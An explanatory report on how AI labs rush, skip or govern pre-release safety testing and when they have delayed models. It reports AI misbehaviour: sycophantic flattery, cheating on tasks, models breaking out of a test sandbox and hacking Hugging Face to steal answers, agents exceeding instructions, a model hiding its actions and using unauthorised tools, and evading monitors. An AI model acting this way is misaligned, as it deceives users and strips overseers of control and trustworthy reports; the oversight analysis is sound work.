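In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing its sources, that OpenAI executives wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's conference, so they gave safety staff nine days to test it. The staff worked up to 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. According to the same sources, a further analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's published safety report rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, a level at which the company's framework allowed release. A longer test might therefore have led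 to the same decision, though some employees told the Journal that it might have given the team time to fix the problem first.

This is the best evidence so far that a company shortened a safety test because of a rival's release schedule. It comes from unnamed sources, but the two newspapers' accounts agree on most points, and OpenAI disputed the claims about the testing's quality more than those about its length.

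### From months to days

By the following spring, short safety tests had apparently become normal. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, a claim that Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and many other outlets repeated. Some testers had less than a week. All of these reports rely on the same eight people, some of whom were OpenAI staff and others outside testers. One, who was working on OpenAI's soon-to-launch o3 model, said testing had been more thorough when the technology "was less important", according to Windows Central.

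GPT-4's testers, by comparison, had six months. One of them told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities came to light only after two months, and TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) includes the same detail. If so, a test lasting a few days could miss similar abilities. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, though, because the company spent much of those six months training GPT-4 to behave better, and its staff were inventing many of the tests as they went.

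OpenAI replied that automated tests now did more in less time. JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said it had struck a "good balance" between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a reasonable answer for some tests. A computer can put thousands of biology questions to a model and mark the answers overnight, and nothing is lost by taking a day instead of a month. But automation doesn't speed up a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work, and it only partly replaces an expert who spends weeks trying to get a model to do something nobody had thought to test for.

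City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports a more serious complaint from inside the company, that it no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons. OpenAI's safety report for o3 does describe biological tests, so the dispute must be about how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, which is difficult to judge from a list of scores.

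The Financial Times' sources also said that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI replied that the versions were "basically identical". That assumption could be wrong, as with the 737 MAX software.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for companies, had early access to o3. It said it had done its evaluation in a relatively short time and would have liked longer. In those few weeks it still found that the model sometimes cheated on its tasks, but it warned that it might have missed other abilities.

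In the safety report for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used the model to debug the software that tested it. Anthropic itself pointed out that a misaligned model could use this opportunity to tamper with the measurements of its own abilities, but did not find that this had happened.

### The update that flattered people

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT far too quick to agree with users, including when they were angry or about to do something rash. AI researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about how the update came to be released.

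OpenAI used automated tests to measure the model's abilities and general behaviour, and experienced staff talked to it in sessions they called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of everyone else.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good and users liked it, but some of the expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns because the numbers were favourable.

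OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call". It finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began restoring the old version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. One probable cause of the fault was a training change that rewarded the model for answers users had given a thumbs-up. Users in the trial also approved of the updated model, which made the fault look like an improvement.

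In a real change to its release process, the company promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the usage figures were good.

OpenAI's account mentions no deadline, and another month of the same tests might have made no difference. Product pressure instead affected how the company weighed the evidence. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, reported in November 2025 that people in the trial had been more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. OpenAI gave that result more weight than a doubt the testers couldn't quantify.

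### ChatGPT and users in distress

The same New York Times investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The sycophantic update was live for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases. The cases also don't establish that ChatGPT caused the crises, since some people may have turned to it because they were already unwell.

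OpenAI had made its models safer by the autumn. But the Times reported that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users, declared a "Code Orange" and set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This put the company under pressure to restore some of the warmth it had just removed for safety reasons.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging a direct link between rushed safety testing and the death of their son Adam. He killed himself that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI brought forward GPT-4o's launch to beat Google and cut months of planned safety testing to a week, after Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. It also alleges that OpenAI tested the model's answers about self-harm with isolated questions, even though the danger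 lay in long conversations. The allegations about the launch partly repeat earlier newspaper reports.

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said in its court response that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards, and that GPT-4o had gone through mental health testing before release. But the company had already acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on.

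### Launches without a safety report

System cards are most useful on the day of the launch, but several arrived much later.

| Model or product | Launch | Safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 12 weeks |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 3 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | 3 weeks |
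| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No system card | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 6 weeks |

Google had promised governments, at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, that it would be open about its models' risks. When asked about the missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model's safety. But paying subscribers had been using the model since the day of its release. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

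OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. This was defensible, since OpenAI already had more capable models, but it left the company to decide for itself which launches needed a report.

xAI gave outsiders the least to go on. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it for launching Grok 4, which it advertised as the world's most intelligent model, without publishing any safety results. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. For six weeks there was no way to check what it had tested or what it had found.

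A company that publishes its safety report late may have finished its tests on time and taken a month to write up the results. But if it can get its marketing material ready by launch day and leaves the safety report for later, it has chosen to prioritize marketing over the report.

### Grok's images

OECD's *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of Causing User Harm Amid Legal Disputes* (2026) records that Musk, who owns xAI, cited the suicide lawsuits against OpenAI in a deposition and claimed that Grok had a safer record. By the time the deposition became news in February 2026, Grok had also caused a scandal.

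From late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of real women so that they appeared in underwear or less, and Grok posted the altered images in public replies. Some of the pictures were of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

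xAI first limited the feature to paying users and then, in mid-January, blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations.

This case has the clearest victims of any here, but there is no public record of what tests xAI ran on the image feature. The Washington Post reported in February that the company had relaxed its limits on sexual content to make Grok more popular, and that safety staff at X had warned managers that its tools could produce such images. If so, the managers would have learned little new from more testing.

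### Meta's automated reviews

A similar change at Meta concerned features on Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook more than tests of new AI models. For years, human reviewers had assessed the privacy and social risks of a new feature before it could launch. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta was also considering automating assessments in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

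Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complicated ones. A former executive told NPR that launching more features faster, with less scrutiny, would create higher risks. Both could be right, but much depends on who decides that a feature is low-risk. In most cases, that decision now starts with a form completed by the team that wants to launch the feature. NPR's documents described a plan and gave no example of a harmful feature that a human reviewer would have stopped.

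### OpenAI's disputed safeguards in 2026

The more recent disputes are about companies' internal use of models as well as public launches. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards when a model reaches a "High" level of hacking ability. One of these safeguards is meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them while they use it heavily for internal research.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first to reach this level, and in February 2026 safety experts accused OpenAI of launching it without that safeguard. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the rule applied only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown it.

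That answer became harder to rely on for newer models in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke out of a locked-down test environment at OpenAI. They hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. The models reportedly worked on their own for days. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked where the safeguards were now.

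Several experts told Nolan that at least one of the models seemed to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Whether a model reached it is debatable, because the definition refers to finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about this, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

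Two months later, Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported on emails in which staff worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Neither the emails nor Nolan's account establishes that a launch date was the reason for the weak monitoring.

### Which checks failed, and did anyone get hurt?

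| What went wrong | Cases | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Check skipped | GPT-4 in India; possibly GPT-4 Turbo and the safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex | Microsoft conceded the first; the others are in dispute |
| Check shortened | GPT-4o in 2024; OpenAI's models in early 2025; Meta's product reviews | OpenAI accepts that testing got shorter and denies that it got worse; Meta says it automates only low-risk reviews |
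| Result or warning overruled | GPT-4o's sycophantic update; Grok's images | OpenAI admits the first; the second rests on press reports |
| Report late or missing | GPT-4o, deep research, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 4 | Publication dates are public; the reasons are mostly not |

Nobody has yet shown that shorter testing caused harm in any of these cases. An investigator would have to show that a fault hurt someone, that the testing the company cut would have caught it, and that the company would have acted on the result. The last condition can't be assumed, since Bing's wider launch went ahead despite complaints from India, and the sycophantic update went ahead despite testers' doubts.

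Grok clearly caused harm, but there is no evidence that xAI shortened its testing. There is good evidence that OpenAI shortened testing of GPT-4o in 2024, though the company disputes that the model caused the harm attributed to it. The Hugging Face break-in damaged another company. A missing safeguard may have caused it, but confirming that depends on what OpenAI's review finds and how much of the review OpenAI publishes.

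The Raines' lawsuit is the only case in which someone alleges every step from a competitor's launch date to a death. The most useful document would be OpenAI's testing plan for GPT-4o from before it chose the 13 May launch date. If the plan included tests of long conversations with users in distress and the company dropped them to save time, the Raines would have a much stronger case. If OpenAI never planned such tests, the fault lay in what it thought to test for, and a later launch might not have helped.

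## Who can stop a release inside the companies?

The testers who thought OpenAI's flattering update seemed slightly off could report their doubts, but they couldn't stop the launch. The process is similar at other companies, where staff test the model and write up the results, somebody reviews them, and a few senior people decide whether to release it. The table shows the process at five companies under their published rules. The rows for Meta and xAI describe their 2025 frameworks.

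| | Who tests | Who reviews | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety staff in several teams | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | The board | A board committee; the public, for major launches |
| Anthropic | Internal experts | Colleagues and usually some outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust must approve in one special case | Board, trust, staff and public |
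| Google DeepMind | Internal testers, sometimes with outside experts | An "appropriate governance function" | Launch Review forum | Unclear | The public, through model cards |
| Meta | Internal and some outside experts | Leaders from several disciplines | An unnamed leadership team | Unclear | The public, through model documentation |
| xAI | xAI's staff | No named body | Unclear | Unclear | The public, through published results |

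### OpenAI

OpenAI's testers write one report on what a model can do and another on the safeguards they plan for it. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group reads both, judges how much risk would remain with those safeguards in place, and recommends whether to launch. The group consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, top leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it still based its handling of the most serious risks on this framework.

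*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes two further rules that weaken the group's position. Leadership is responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", and it can make them without the group. The board can reverse a decision, but only if it learns of the problem, and a reversal after launch comes too late to prevent some kinds of harm. OpenAI didn't name the group's members when it published the current framework in April 2025, so outsiders couldn't tell whether any of them had launch targets.

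In July 2026 OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, senior staff in existing teams now handle biological and cyber risks separately, and no single team has a full view of the risks. The advisory group may therefore be the only group below the top leadership that considers all the results together.

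### Anthropic

The decision-makers at Anthropic are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the version that took effect on 8 July, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The two executives then make "the ultimate determination" and send it, with the report and the internal criticism, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

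Anthropic's board and trust usually hear about a decision after the two executives have made it. They have to approve it only when the company's case rests largely on the claim that its model adds little to the risks other companies' models already pose. A company in a race would be tempted to rely on this argument, so it makes sense to require more people to approve a release that depends on it.

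Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to ask for an outside review of a report, and it must approve the reviewers. An outside review is compulsory only when a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has removed important information from the report's public version. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, calls the capability condition "a very high bar".

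That bar may be closer than it sounds, because Anthropic defines "highly capable" by the same threshold for AI-accelerated progress that it told investors it might imminently meet. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and so has a large say in whether a model has reached the threshold. The officer also approves launches, oversees the resources for safety work and receives reports of policy violations. Staff who distrust the officer can report to another executive instead, and complaints about the officer must go to a board member. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who, as chief science officer, also helped lead the research that the policy was meant to restrain.

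### Google DeepMind

Who reviews Google DeepMind's models has become less clear. Google DeepMind (2025) promised to put a model with critical capabilities on general release only after the right "corporate governance body" had approved its safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework at that time named three councils that might do this. The next version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", and the phrase remains in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

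Google's *Progress Report* (2026) is more specific about launches. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. A separate council of senior Google managers and members of its parent company's board advises on artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities). Google describes the launch forum only briefly and doesn't explain who sits on it or what happens if they disagree with the head of the lab. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, found it unclear which body could halt a release independently of the executives. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework's latest version, calls the new governance section "thin".

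Google DeepMind may also skip its full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function finds the risk acceptable. Some exception of this kind is reasonable, but GPT-4's trial in India was also a limited release, and the dispute there was over whether the model needed a review at all.

### Meta and xAI

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, assessed a 2025 framework in which Meta set out fairly clear rules for what happens at each level of risk. The framework started with particular catastrophes and identified the abilities a model would need to cause them. A leadership team decided whether to release a model. Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of those catastrophes, so a model that was only as dangerous as a rival's might not count.

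xAI's path is the hardest to follow. SaferAI gave it 10% for its rules on launch decisions and 0% for reporting risks to senior management. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. An early draft of xAI's framework did contain specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, launched in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final framework, published that August, left them out. xAI may have had a good technical reason for the change, but it didn't publish one.

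### What makes a gate strong

Suppose Heron's testers finally run their laboratory trial, and novices who use the model succeed 30% more often than novices who don't. If the company decided in January that an increase above 20% would block the launch, the launch stops. If its rule instead refers to "meaningful uplift", a common phrase in these frameworks, people have to agree on what counts as meaningful with the launch a week away.

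OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, describes test scores, set in advance, that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. The final finding also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". That judgement can favour caution, and OpenAI says it has treated some models as over a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. But it could equally favour a launch, and readers can't predict from the framework which it will favour.

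Companies are even vaguer about how well their safeguards must work. A measurable rule might require attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous answers to succeed less than 1% of the time. None of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored above 10% for rules like this. Google DeepMind has moved away from numbers in at least one case. Its threshold for models that speed up AI research once gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example, but a later version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

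A numerical threshold doesn't help much if nobody can measure whether it has been reached. Anthropic's current threshold for AI-accelerated progress is a doubling of the expected rate, sustained for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Two honest people could disagree about whether a given year's progress met it. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

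A written record makes it harder to override a warning quietly, because executives must give their reasons before they know how the launch will turn out. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. Anthropic gives its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, any of whom could object if the public version gave a false impression.

Records also help outsiders judge changes to the rules. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that this would prevent rushed work. Outsiders can disagree about whether Anthropic was learning or loosening a rule it had broken, but they know what happened, which they don't in the case of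 xAI's missing thresholds.

Requiring approval for a public launch does not restrict a company's internal use of a model. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for external releases. For models that can speed up AI research, its requirements also cover internal use that it considers high-risk. Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but its staff may have been using the model for weeks by then. OpenAI's legal framework covers internal use only "in some cases".

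OpenAI has since gone further in practice. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, reports "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Alignment here means whether the model does what its developers intend, and "blocking" means that staff can't start using a model that fails. This check can stop a release, and it comes at the right stage. OpenAI announced it in September, after its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face.

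### Separating the checkers from the schedule

Even a precise rule is weak if the people who apply it answer to someone with a launch date to meet. NASA learned this from the loss of two space shuttles, Challenger and Columbia. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven people on board, because foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem, much as they had with the eroded O-rings before the Challenger accident. During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers didn't obtain them.

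The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that the shuttle programme was responsible for its schedule, its budget and its own safety requirements. It could therefore waive a requirement that threatened a deadline. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the requirements and alone could waive them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

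NASA's technical authorities in engineering and safety are funded separately from the projects they check, and they can take a disagreement up to NASA's Administrator. In June 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for the shuttle Discovery because they still worried that foam could break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and they accepted his decision because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged. Discovery flew safely that July.

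Griffin had the same final say that AI executives have, and one safe flight doesn't prove that he was right. But the objectors had independent funding and put their names to their objections, and the public knew about the override before the launch. At OpenAI, by contrast, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether a safeguard rule applied to the model, and OpenAI interpreted the rule itself while wanting to launch the model. The Columbia investigators' design would have given that interpretation to a separate office.

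An AI company would find this design hard to copy. NASA's engineers had decades of technical standards to enforce, whereas AI testers still disagree about what to measure. Many people qualified to run such an office hold shares in the company or helped build the model.

In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, suggests that AI companies could divide responsibility for risk as banks and other large companies do. At Heron, the teams that build and sell the model would manage the risks they create. A specialist risk team would set the rules and challenge those teams' decisions. Internal auditors would check whether both groups were doing what they claimed, and would report to the board instead of the chief executive.

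In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett argued that internal auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact for whistleblowers. In Heron's case, they would find out that the novice trial had used the April version of the model and tell the board, but they wouldn't decide whether Heron was safe enough to release.

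Few AI companies promise internal audits. In SaferAI's study, seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% for internal audit, and Anthropic scored 25%. SaferAI's researchers couldn't tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge them. Anthropic pays for an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check whether it followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. Brundage and colleagues want outside audits to examine how companies make safety decisions as well as the models.

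Having all these parts doesn't guarantee much. Many banks had separate risk departments and internal auditors before the 2008 financial crisis and still lost enormous sums, partly because risk managers lacked the standing to stop profitable business.

### How two outside groups graded the companies

Two assessments compare the companies' governance directly. For the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, with four indicators for governance and accountability. The institute's staff gathered public documents, research and news reports up to 3 June, and surveyed the companies about practices that outsiders can't see. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the experts' letter grades.

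SaferAI graded the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked the results. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company could have scored 54% by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion.

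| Company | Future of Life Institute grade for governance | SaferAI score for governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 49% |
| OpenAI | C | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 12% |
| Meta | D+ | 15% |
| xAI | F | 16% |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | Not assessed |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral | F | Not assessed |

Both groups ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second among the five companies they both assessed. They disagreed about the other three, most of all about xAI, which failed the institute's assessment but scored higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's. A likely reason is that SaferAI gave credit for written promises, such as xAI's protections for whistleblowers, while the institute's experts could also consider what companies had done.

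The institute's first recommendation to OpenAI was to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It advised Google DeepMind to clarify who has the authority to decide, appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits. It told xAI to connect its thresholds to its deployment decisions. The change at OpenAI would give the group a veto, but the group would still consist of OpenAI's own leaders, so it would lack the independence that the Columbia investigators wanted.

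Eight of the twelve companies SaferAI rated scored 10% or less for risk culture, but the scores reflect what companies write more than how their staff behave. Anthropic got 50% because it requires regular training in information security, and xAI got the same score for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

This problem affects most of the study, as the study itself acknowledges. OpenAI scored 90% for having an advisory committee, even though its leaders may make decisions without consulting it. The study also graded a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall and scored 38% on governance, higher than OpenAI. The study discloses this involvement. The institute's index draws on wider evidence, but much of it comes from public documents, and companies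 choose what to write in their survey answers.

The institute also campaigns on the risks of AI. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and it says the index is meant to create "reputational pressure". Several of its experts are well-known advocates of stricter rules. Their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether one harsh grader lowered a company's result. A strict panel would probably lower every company's grade, though, which should distort the ranking less than the grades. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, which SaferAI also found by a separate method, is therefore more reliable than the difference between a C and a C−.

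### The case for leaving it to executives

Companies have reasons for letting their leaders make the final decision. Google DeepMind argues that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, so its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It also argues that safeguards should be in proportion to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". After a year under its first policy, Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility. A rule written before a model exists may turn out to test the wrong thing.

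Executives can also weigh considerations that a safety group might not see, such as a security flaw in the old model that the new one fixes. A reviewer with a veto gets the blame for a disaster but rarely for delaying a useful medical tool by six months, and so may demand more evidence than the risk justifies. Making one person responsible also has some merit, because committee members can easily blame each other.

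Another argument against rigid rules is that they can distort risk assessments. If crossing a threshold automatically stops a launch, everyone who wants the launch has a reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it. Testers may feel less pressure to skew their results when executives can openly accept a risk.

These are decent arguments for giving executives the final decision, but much weaker ones for letting them skip the advisers or keep an override to themselves. Executives also have more to gain from a launch than almost anyone else in the company. OpenAI could address part of this by adapting the rule Anthropic has for its special case and requiring the board committee's approval before any launch that the Safety Advisory Group opposes. It could also publish how many times its leaders have rejected the group's advice. If they never have, executives may be listening, or the group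 may have learned to recommend only what they will accept. The written recommendations would help to show which.

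## When have safety rules delayed or cancelled a model?

Since July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed, restricted or cancelled models for safety reasons. Most of the delays and restrictions lasted weeks rather than months. A published safety framework clearly required the company to act in only one of these cases, OpenAI's slowdown of its Astra model in August 2026. The other decisions were judgement calls, and most of those in the second half of 2026 came soon after an embarrassing incident.

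### Three early cases

On 11 July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model in years, which the company had planned to release the following week, saying it needed time for more safety tests. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so its developer can't recall it or add a filter later. To assess the risk, researchers trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might, and concluded that it still fell short of the framework's "High" level. OpenAI released the model on 5 August. The delay cost the company little income because the model was free.

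ChatGPT's adult mode was a feature rather than a model. Altman had promised in October 2025 that verified adults could have erotic conversations with the chatbot from December. OpenAI missed that date and shelved the feature indefinitely in March 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's own well-being advisers had objected, and that its age-estimation system had at one stage misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. But OpenAI was also dropping side projects to concentrate on its main products, so this is weak evidence that it put safety ahead of a commercial priority.

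In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because of its hacking ability. Selected organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

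In June, about nine weeks later, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. An Anthropic product manager called this release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

### OpenAI's summer of 2026

OpenAI stopped and restarted work on its models several times that summer. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. Staff saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access. One problem was that each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and rebuilt its monitoring to follow whole sequences of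 actions.

That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

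On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, its next large model, had a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Axios reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach.

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed how far it had slowed down:

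- It had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.
- Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.
- A significant number of other jobs involving Astra were waiting until they met stricter security rules, with safety work first in the queue.
- New monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the work it monitored. If staff couldn't dismiss one of its most serious alerts within 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the activity.

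OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. It hadn't previously given a launch date, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay. By then, the company had concluded that the model did reach the Critical level. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that a limited set of organisations got the model first, with other paying customers to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers kept access to its strongest hacking abilities.

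The evidence on the new safeguards was mixed. OpenAI reported that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was harder to monitor. It was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to commit sabotage. OpenAI launched it anyway, judging that its better behaviour and the other protections were enough.

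### A six-day pause and a cancelled model

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites that summer. Hours later it paused training of its latest models and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). The immediate cause seems to have been a different incident. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access that month.

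Three days into the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Gangwar explained in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) that the model had tried to hide what it had or hadn't done during tasks, and had used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking permission. It had also become more persistent, which is useful in an assistant that works alone but makes overstepping more dangerous.

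News reports differed on whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled GPT-6.1. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that the company would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If GPT-6.2 was largely a repaired GPT-6.1, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for much the same product. If OpenAI instead abandoned GPT-6.1, it also lost the work that went into that model.

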